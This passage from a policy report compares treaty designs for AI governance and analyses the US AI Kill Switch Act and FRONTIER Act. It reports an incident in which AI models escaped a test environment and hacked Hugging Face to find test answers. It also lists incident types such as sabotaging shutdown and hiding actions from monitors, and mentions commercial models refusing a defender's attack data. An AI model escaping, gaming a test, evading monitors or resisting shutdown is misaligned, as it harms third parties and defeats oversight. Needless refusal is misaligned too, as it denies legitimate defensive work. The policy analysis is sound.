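The weighting by tonnage is also hard to transfer. Ships are registered in many countries, so it takes several governments to reach half the world's fleet. If an AI treaty weighted objections by computing capacity, the United States could block every amendment alone, because it hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, according to a 2025 estimate cited by Wilkinson and colleagues. The Montreal Protocol's double test is safer, at least for cuts that the parties have already scheduled. To cancel one,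 a country with most of the computers would still have to persuade two-thirds of the other governments voting.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after three years of negotiation prompted by COVID-19, but no country can sign it yet. Greenup and Morich (2025) report in *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* that one of the last sessions ran for more than 24 hours. The final dispute, over sharing manufacturing technology, ended when negotiators added a footnote defining the words "as mutually agreed". Slovakia then unexpectedly called for a vote in committee, and the text passed by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the WHO, took no part in these sessions.

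The hardest subject to negotiate was an exchange in which countries where an outbreak begins would quickly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make with them. Negotiators put the principle in the agreement and left the details to an annex. They also added a clause, now Article 31, under which the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

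The agreement does set one number (text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, each "participating manufacturer" must aim to give the WHO access to 20% of its output as it is produced, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But a footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If companies that make half of the world's vaccines took part, the WHO would get 10% of the supply, with as little as 5% free. If hardly any took part, it would get almost nothing. The core therefore states the duty and the amount but not who is covered, which a core needs to specify.

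The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026, but on May 1, WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time. The new target was the Assembly of 2027, or December 2026 if they finished early (*Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*, 2026). The September round still dealt with basic matters, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the laboratories and databases that would take part, and the make-up of an advisory group (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Ramakrishnan found the mood calm and saw the positions converging. Americo Zampetti, an EU negotiator, was more pessimistic that month and warned that ideological polarisation could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

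Much of the dispute is about how firmly to bind companies. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September talks called for contracts with manufacturers. African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region they come from, and that a manufacturer gets access only after accepting its terms and signing a contract with the WHO. But companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere, as Cullinan (2026) notes in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access.

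The November round ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing it. The agreement does not yet bind any country, nearly seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

Deferring the subject allowed governments to adopt the rest of the agreement, when they might otherwise have adopted nothing. Making signature depend on the annex also protects developing countries. If richer countries could bring the agreement into force without the annex, they would have less reason to make concessions in it. Algeria, speaking for the African group, calls access and benefits "two inseparable pillars".

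But the link means that the annex also delays provisions on other subjects, including supply chains, research and finance. And this annex has none of the usual advantages of one. The Pandemic Agreement does contain an easy procedure, much like the Vienna Convention's, under which a technical annex binds every party that doesn't object within six months. But that procedure only works once the agreement is in force, and a bargain over who gets vaccines isn't technical anyway.

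The negotiators could have written an interim rule to apply until the parties adopted something better. Under a 2011 arrangement, the WHO already has contracts with companies that receive samples of pandemic influenza, and the agreement could have extended similar contracts to other pathogens. Developing countries might have refused an interim rule they thought too weak, since interim rules often become permanent. Still, the rule would have given everyone something to lose if the talks failed, as the FDA's draft food labels did.

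### Three AI treaties with different cores

Existing AI texts differ a great deal in what they settle first:

| Text | In the core | Left for later | If the later part never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Governments must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The measures, which each country chooses | General duties on governments, with no limit on any model |
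| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (proposed 2024) | Common aims on sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions | Specific duties, in protocols | Common aims and a place to meet |
| Draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | A ban on large training runs, limits on research, tracking of AI chips, and inspection | Later changes to the technical limits | The ban applies anyway |

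The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, partly because the convention requires little that is definite. A government can apply its principles to private companies directly or address the risks from those companies by other means, and it need not apply the convention to national security. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The convention is nearly the reverse of the Montreal Protocol, because its core is both vague and very hard to change.

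The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian policy institute, has proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. It follows the Vienna model most closely and would let governments begin with what they agree on. However, this approach may be too slow for AI. Vienna to Montreal took two and a half years, which was quick for diplomacy, and the first cut in CFCs came almost six years after that. The most capable AI models of 2024 are already far behind those of 2026. The institute's paper calls for urgent work on the convention and its protocols. That seems right, because if governments adopted a framework after a disaster with no protocol drafted, they would miss the chance to agree on one while the political will lasted.

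A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, goes to the other extreme. Written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, whose limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations came up earlier, it settles almost every hard question in the core. It is specific enough that two officials who disagreed about AI would build much the same regime from it. But governments would have to accept all of it at once, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist.

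Their choice follows from how they see the danger. Ozone loss builds up over decades, so a treaty could start weak and be strengthened every few years. If a single training run could be fatal, the first version of the treaty has to work. They also expect the United States and China to distrust each other, and a ban that neither can check might be worse than none, since it would hold back only the country that kept to it. Someone who mainly fears a series of damaging but survivable accidents has much less reason to insist on a complete treaty at the start, and can begin with notification.

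### Leicht's case against agreeing too early

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks most work on international AI agreements is wasted effort. His *The Early Death of International AI Governance* begins with the naval arms race that continued after the First World War despite reasonable arguments against it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht thinks AI will follow the same pattern, for three reasons.

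The United States and China, the governments that matter here, have little to gain from a treaty. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and it mostly wants things unrelated to AI from other countries. Both governments would have to show outsiders models and data centres that they increasingly treat as strategic secrets. Engineers have made verification more feasible, but a suspicious government could still find it unacceptable. Smaller countries lack both the leverage and the expertise to push the United States and China.

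Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht argues that India and the EU hardly reacted to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. If their foreign ministries had understood what was at stake, he says, India would have fought its place in the second tier and the EU would have protested at having its members split between tiers.

His last reason, that governments' priorities will change while they negotiate, is probably the most important for a drafter. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became a matter of economic policy, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials, saw no reason to respect compromises made for other purposes, and nearly let the act fail. A treaty takes longer than the act did, and AI may surprise governments several more times before one is finished.

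He expects agreements to come afterwards instead, each a narrow response to something that has gone wrong, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leaders will make them at short notice, with whatever advisers they can find. He doesn't think this is a good way to make policy, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning because anger at Germany outweighed expert advice.

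Wilkinson and colleagues accept most of the diagnosis but argue that calm periods are useful because little is at stake. A government can help write a text without promising to sign it, and can sign it without paying for anything yet. They add that some preparation needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a market shock caused by AI.

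Like Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht wants proposals ready "in the drawer". He wants them narrow and modular, written in the language of the field where the crisis occurs, and still useful if leaders in a hurry adopt only part of them. They differ on what governments should settle beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on the main obligations in the first draft, but Leicht's point about the AI Act suggests that such an agreement won't survive the event that makes it relevant.

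The treaties in this section mostly support Leicht's view on that point. Before Chernobyl, experts had agreed on wording and procedures, but governments had promised nothing. Before Kigali, a few countries had a text that others still opposed. Vienna is the best counterexample, since governments made commitments before they knew how bad the damage was, and the talks they kept going were well advanced when the evidence came in. Leicht could correctly reply that they had committed to very little, but a small commitment that keeps negotiators meeting may be worth having, and his argument gives no strong reason against it.

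His preference for modular texts has a limit, though. A duty to notify works with any number of countries, but a ban on large training runs does not work if leaders adopt it in a hurry and leave out the inspections.

### The invented rule as a treaty

For the invented rule, these cases suggest something like this:

> (a) A party that learns of an AI attack or an escaped model that could harm another country shall tell that country within 24 hours. This duty begins when three countries have ratified.
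>
> (b) Each party shall stop companies in its territory from releasing a model covered by Annex A until a public body has tested it under Annex B. This duty begins when countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified.
>
> (c) Until the parties adopt Annex B, each party shall use its own tests and publish them.
>
> (d) The parties may change either annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing.

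Notification can begin with three countries, as it did after Chernobyl, because it is useful even between a few. Testing needs more members, because a country that tested its models alone would put its companies at a disadvantage and leave its hospitals exposed to other countries' untested models. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by not taking effect until its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and (b) sets the same kind of condition for computing capacity. The United States could keep (b) from taking effect by not joining, but a testing treaty without the United States would miss many of the most capable models anyway.

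Paragraph (c) is there because of the pandemic agreement. If the parties argue about tests for years, the duty to test still applies, and companies that face different national tests will want a common one. Some governments will publish a test that every model passes, but other parties can at least see that it is worthless and refuse to accept its results.

The drafter could make (d) stronger by binding objectors too, as the Montreal Protocol does. That would stop a government from opting out whenever the limits tighten, but it would give the United States and China another reason not to join. A compromise would bind every government to changes in the numbers in Annex A, up to a fixed amount each year, and let governments object to any other change.

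## A test case: the US bills of July 2026

In July 2026 the US Congress faced an AI scare and had two drafts available, one short and one long. On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company did not know whose model the agent ran on. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own on July 21.

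According to OpenAI (2026), its models escaped a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, and neither company reported deaths or large financial losses. General news outlets, including DW, reported the story within a day. DW's article, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), quoted OpenAI's description of the breach as an "unprecedented cyber incident".

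On July 23, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

The breach gave legislators an occasion to introduce bills that mostly existed already, much as Kingdon would have predicted. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shorter bill, is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. Its drafters therefore wrote it without knowing about the event they would use to promote it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped July 22, but much of it comes from the Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft its sponsors published in June.

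### A switch and an order to use it

The core of the Kill Switch Act fits in one sentence: the largest AI companies must be able to shut down their models, and the government may order them to do so after a serious incident. The whole bill is only about 2,000 words long, though it fills 15 pages because the House prints bills in large type.

It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through an online service or similar means and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes its model for anyone to download may fall outside this definition. Even if it were covered, it couldn't shut down other people's copies.

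The bill gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, 90 days to write a rule requiring companies to have a kill switch. That is very little time for a federal rule. If the department misses the deadline, no requirement takes effect automatically, so companies have no duty to build the switch.

Under the rule, a company would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The department would renew the rule every year, along with the definitions of the companies and systems covered. This is a good way to keep the thresholds current, because the department could raise or lower both the $100 million and the $500 million figures, but it is a lot of work for an agency that gets no new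 money from the bill. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are due only after 180 days, three months later than the rule they would help companies follow.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated framework that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. But under the bill's text, the department need only "consider" requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

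Considering the milder measures is not enough, because a full shutdown can hurt the people defending against an attack. Hugging Face used AI to help detect its intruder and then to reconstruct what had happened. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. A defender without that option could lose its tools during an attack if the government shut down the model it relied on.

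The emergency power applies when the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary may then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. This default trigger favours the government, but the company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Neither the order nor the act has an expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting the order.

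A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be about 15% of that. It might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off its main product, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

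### Would the breach have counted?

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

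These count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception is sensible because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn from it. If each such result could bring a shutdown order, they would have a reason to test less.

But the Hugging Face breach happened during a structured evaluation run by OpenAI. OpenAI says the models were still trying to solve the problem it had set them when they broke into Hugging Face. Its lawyers could argue that the whole episode took place within structured testing, so there was no covered incident and the Secretary had no power to order anything.

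The department could reply, with good reason, that the test legally ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, *other* structured testing could well include tests in an uncontrolled one. A judge might avoid this result by interpreting the vague phrase in light of the specific one beside it, or by considering the exception's purpose, given that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

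The department's reading is probably the better one, but far from certain. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the department, possibly while the model was still running.

Even without the exception, the breach has to match one of the four kinds. Nobody reported deaths, $100 million in damage or a refusal to shut down. Concealment is possible, but OpenAI's statement does not settle it. That leaves loss of control. OpenAI could argue that solving the test was the goal it intended and that only the method was a surprise. The department could answer that the bill's examples of loss of control include a model that alters safety restrictions without permission, which is close to what happened.

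A smaller doubt is whether OpenAI would be covered. The definition of a covered company depends on offering a system to others, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI would probably be covered anyway because it sells other large models, but a company that had built only the prototype would not be.

Lieu's office says the Kill Switch Act "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the breach and the flaw that led to the Fable 5 order. The claim about the flaw also looks doubtful, because officials feared future misuse, and the bill gives the Secretary power only once an incident "has occurred".

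In other respects the definition is too broad. If a model hides one trivial action from a monitor, that counts as a covered incident even if it causes no harm, so false alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. The word "proportionate" is the main protection against an excessive response.

The drafter could fix the testing exception with one more sentence:

> Conduct during a test is a covered incident if it affects a computer, account or person outside the environment that the company set up for the test.

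Two officials who disagreed about AI would both conclude that the breach met this definition. But only Congress could add the sentence. Under the bill, the department can revise the size thresholds for who is covered every year, though a legislature could at least have guessed at those. It can't revise the definition of an incident, even though a phrase in that definition might have made the law fail in its first case.

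### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long and has a different aim. Most of it requires developers to disclose and check catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve, for example, help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

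| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register |
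| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continually whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a well-funded start-up with almost no sales that trains a very large model must at least report incidents and publish a report when it releases a model. The June draft would have placed no obligations on such a company.

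The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan had allowed 15 days for the ordinary report, as the Kill Switch Act does. If OpenAI had recognised its own models on July 16, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 19, two days before the company spoke publicly, while the Kill Switch Act would have allowed it to wait until July 31.

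The breach would also fit the FRONTIER Act's definition more easily. "Loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident under the bill, even during testing. The only exception for testing covers a model that deceives its developer in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach qualified. But the sponsors wrote of losing control over "a deployed model" in a later section, which suggests they knew how to exclude unreleased models when they wanted to.

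A suspension order would have been harder to justify. The Secretary of Commerce may restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The breach came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary can act before a disaster happens, and so could have argued that models capable of this break-in might do far worse the next week. But that argument would still have required evidence of a present or impending danger of that size.

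The orders are much more carefully limited than those in the Kill Switch Act. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company asks on the first day, it gets a decision by about day 31, and the provisional order ends a week later unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order needs written reasons and lasts 90 days. The first renewal therefore comes after at most 135 days and requires a new finding.

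The weak point is that, except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before a court could review the order. The Kill Switch Act lets a company challenge an order in court immediately, but the order might never end. A drafter could combine early court review with a fixed end date.

The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $10 million a day for breaking an order, half the maximum under the Kill Switch Act. But a person who wilfully breaks an order can also go to prison for up to ten years, so executives can't treat the penalties as just a business expense.

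The standard for outside assessors is less precise. They must judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expects AI to cure cancer could accept dangers that a more sceptical one would reject. The bill presents this political choice as a technical one and leaves it to private firms that the government licenses and the developers hire.

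Bullock complained that, under the June draft, a developer might not have to act on its auditor's findings. This text only partly addresses that complaint. A very large developer must state within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The text leaves the rules on when correction is compulsory to later regulations.

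### What came out of the June draft

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of the earlier draft. The other parts covered many topics, including job training, fraud, research, data centre cooling and a renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law. Dropping them shortened the bill without weakening the oversight of AI developers, and gave other committees fewer reasons to claim jurisdiction over it.

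The sponsors also cut part of the oversight section. The draft protected employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. An employer who punished them for reporting would have owed double back pay, and no employment contract could have waived the protection. The FRONTIER Act omits these protections, though it lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. State whistleblower rules may fill part of the gap, since the bill doesn't list them among the subjects on which it overrides state law.

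The bill also dropped the draft's funding. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and let it charge fees to cover its costs. The bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorises no funds, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. The new office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days with whatever staff the department could spare.

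The FRONTIER Act also drops the draft's expiry dates. The draft's disclosure duties, audits, rulemaking power and limits on state law would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Making them permanent avoids repeated lapses like those of the cyber information-sharing law, but any mistakes in the bill would last longer.

The most worrying mistake is that the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, although the bill says to take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account. If better methods take developers below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, only Congress can bring them back under the law.

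States might not be able to cover those developers either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the limits on state law are aimed at closely related statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The text bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. This restriction is much narrower than the one in the draft, which would have overridden every state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. But it applies to developers of any size, so a model below the federal threshold could be subject to neither federal nor state rules on these subjects. The word "new" will also cause disputes, because a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

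The draft required outside assessment within a year of enactment. Under the bill, the duty begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with room for a client, and the bill sets no latest start date. This change protects companies from a duty they can't yet meet, but an official who dislikes the scheme could stop it from starting by licensing nobody.

The sponsors made one large addition, a power to issue emergency suspension orders. The draft's table of contents lists no such power, so they added it between June 2 and late July, a period that included both the Fable 5 order and the first news of the breach. The new section is the only authority any federal official, including the president, may use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems to be a response to the Fable 5 order, though an official could get around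 the limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

The text shows signs of hurry. Several provisions refer to lettered subsections of the definitions section, which has only numbered paragraphs. The posted copy also prints the main threshold as "10✖26", which means 260 operations. Committee staff normally catch such errors, and courts can usually work out the intended meaning when they don't.

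### The two bills side by side

| Layer | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty and power | Be able to shut models down; the government may order it | Disclose and check catastrophic risks; the government may suspend a model |
| Body in charge | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Commerce |
| Detail left to the agency | The shutdown duty and the size thresholds, within 90 days and then every year | Minimum content of safety frameworks and licensing of assessors, within 180 days |
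| Staged duties | None, apart from the deadlines for rules | Frameworks, audits and registration after one year; outside assessment once assessors exist |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What opens the emergency power | An incident outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| How an order ends | No set end | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless renewed |
| If the government ignores an appeal | The order stands | A provisional order lapses by day 45 |
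| Changing the thresholds | Up or down | Up only |
| State AI laws | Left alone | Overridden on three subjects |
| Expiry of the act | None | None |

If Congress passed both bills, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act bars any other law from authorising a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. Homeland Security might still be able to act after an incident, on the ground that it was responding to a past event, not an imminent risk. But a company facing a shutdown order would argue that the wrong department had signed it, and the two departments would have to settle the question during an emergency.

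### Did brevity help?

By September 9, the FRONTIER Act had not advanced past committee referral, despite the breach and the publicity. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, with no amendment, hearing or vote after that. Although seven weeks that include the usual August recess is not long for Congress, it is a long delay for a strategy that relies on passing a law within days or weeks of a shock.

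At introduction, the longer bill, the FRONTIER Act, had more support in Congress. It had six sponsors, three from each party, while the announcement of the Kill Switch Act named only Lieu and Moran. This is evidence against the idea that shorter bills attract legislators more easily, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been circulating a draft since early June. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they had developed the bill as part of that larger framework. The seven weeks of discussion may have affected support more than the bill's length did.

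At least one group outside Congress received the short bill more favorably than the longer one. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the short bill a "commonsense safeguard" in Lieu's press release. ARI titled its assessment of the longer bill *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). A longer bill gives even a friendly reader more to object to. But the contrast may exaggerate the difference, because a sponsor's press release is unlikely to include reservations.

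The release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. This is good evidence that people understand and like the core. It reveals little about support for the whole bill, because the poll question was about an off switch, not structured testing. Supporters can use the figure to promote almost any version of the text, including one that wouldn't work.

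One episode can't show whether brevity makes adoption easier. The two bills differ in subject, sponsors, committees and treatment of state law, and any of these could decide which gets further. The FRONTIER Act offers companies relief from three state laws, which might win it more industry support than the Kill Switch Act could gain by being shorter. The breach also may not have opened a policy window. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. If the shock was too small to change what Congress would accept, what happens to these bills is poor evidence of how either design would do after a disaster.

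The episode is better evidence about drafting, because anyone can compare the texts with the event. Neither short nor long drafting prevented serious mistakes. The Kill Switch Act might have failed because of a single phrase, while the FRONTIER Act could gradually stop covering dangerous models because its thresholds move in only one direction. The Kill Switch Act's mistake was easier to catch. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI said that the breach had begun in a test, but the text they posted was still stamped July 13.

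## Keeping a draft ready and testing it against different crises

The text of the Kill Switch Act was ten days old when its sponsors introduced it, and its exception for testing was already a poor fit for the breach. A draft kept for five years before a crisis will go out of date in many more places. Dangerous models get cheaper, courts change how they interpret wording, and the legislator who promised to introduce the bill may lose her seat.

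### What upkeep involves

A shelved proposal needs three matching versions: one page for legislators, the full bill for their lawyers, and a technical annex for the agency. If an engineer lowers the training-cost limit in the annex to $50 million and nobody updates the one-page version, the sponsor will give a journalist the wrong number. Putting the same date on all three versions makes a mismatch easy to spot.

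Each version also needs an owner. The page should belong to someone who talks to legislators, the bill to a lawyer and the annex to someone who tests models. One of them has to be able to approve changes at any hour without calling a meeting.

The owners should write down what the draft takes for granted, with a date. For the invented rule, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption in December 2026 | What would show it is wrong | What to change |
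|---|---|---|
| No model that cost less than $100 million gives a beginner substantial help | Tests find a cheaper model that does | The limit in clause 2 |
| A developer can cut off anyone who misuses its model | Attackers switch to open-weight models | The suspension power |
| Courts will accept a thirty-day suspension | A ruling against a similar power | The length, or the right of appeal |
| The government employs enough testers to staff the Office | Testers leave and nobody replaces them | The start date of the ban |

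Then someone has to check the list on a schedule. In *Witness Statement of Clara Swinson*, Swinson (2023) told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that the board she chaired on preparing the health system for pandemic flu met ten times between 2017 and 2022. Checking the bill text twice a year is probably enough, but the annex on AI may need checking every three months, and all three versions need checking after any serious incident.

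Sponsors have to know the draft before they need it. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that Britain had a ready-made plan for a coronavirus outbreak and that the government ignored it. The 2008 "Break the Glass" memo was better placed because it came from people who worked for the man who would use it. An outside group has to brief legislators and their staff in more than one party, and repeat the briefings after each election.

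### The flu bill that became the Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. One lesson was that ministers would need new powers quickly, so officials drafted a bill and kept it. By January 21, 2020, the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) had 22 clauses and 7 schedules, with a blank for the minister's name.

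According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the government's emergency committee, COBR, decided on February 5 to plan for an emergency bill, and ministers introduced it on March 19. The work took six weeks even though a draft already existed.

*Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office paper of March 9 (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), describes some of that work. Departments had to look again at measures they had rejected for flu and say what else the new virus might require. Most clauses of the bill had an entry that listed the official responsible, when the country would need the power and how the public might react. Someone drafting an AI governance proposal could use the same format. But ten days before the bill was introduced, the entry on registering extra health workers still contained the note "Needs line on how this will help the response".

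The published bill ran to 329 pages, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2020), and Alexandra Sinclair counts 102 sections and 29 schedules in the Act. The House of Commons dealt with the bill in one day, March 23, and it became law on March 25. The Inquiry counts three sitting days for its passage through Parliament, while the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* counts four, apparently by including the day of introduction.

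The flu draft suited the new disease where both diseases created the same problems. It already had clauses to register extra health workers, protect staff against negligence claims, simplify the registration of deaths and close schools. It had none on detaining infectious people, banning gatherings, sick pay, elections or tenants, and officials or ministers added these in 2020. Officials had originally written the food-supply powers for Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

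The bill's largest gap was lockdown. The prime minister announced the first lockdown on the day the Commons debated the bill, yet the Inquiry notes that the Act contained no lockdown power specific to COVID-19. In England the government relied on regulations under a 1984 public health law. The new Act let ministers ban gatherings and close premises, but the Institute for Government found that they never used those powers. The Act contributed to lockdown mainly by giving the Scottish and Northern Irish governments similar powers to make regulations. By March 2022 the UK government had put 582 sets of COVID-19 regulations before Parliament, which meant that much of the law people lived under came from ministers' rules rather than the prepared bill.

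Swinson credits the draft with letting the government legislate quickly. She helped run the preparations and has an interest in saying so, but the dates broadly support her. The March 2026 pandemic strategy from DHSC, the British health department, is less positive, calling the draft a useful starting point with insufficient powers. Officials also had to judge when to use the draft, and in February 2020 they assumed that legislation could wait until the end of March. The Inquiry concludes that they underestimated how early the country would need legal restrictions, and that the rush in mid-March left little time for scrutiny.

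### The emergency law that stayed in the drawer

Britain also had a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, and chose not to use it. The act lets ministers make sweeping regulations, but only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them.

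Officials doubted that an epidemic with weeks of warning met the test of urgency, and a briefing for the prime minister warned that the first use of such extreme powers "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". A Commons committee later disagreed. According to UK Parliament, it thought the 2004 Act could have served as a stop-gap while MPs examined the new bill properly.

The same could happen to an AI emergency power. Experts have predicted AI disasters for years, so a company could argue that the government had time to pass an ordinary law. And if a power looks embarrassingly extreme, ministers may use something else, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls. A milder first step, such as blocking a few accounts, is easier to take without seeming to panic.

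### Can a long text pass quickly?

A long bill can pass quickly. The Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to law, while the American bank rescue, which began as three pages, took longer and grew past a hundred.

This is partly because a British government with a majority largely controls what the Commons debates and when. Hammond and Sweeney expected to settle a fast timetable with the other parties' managers beforehand. Neither an American president nor an outside group with a drafted bill can do that.

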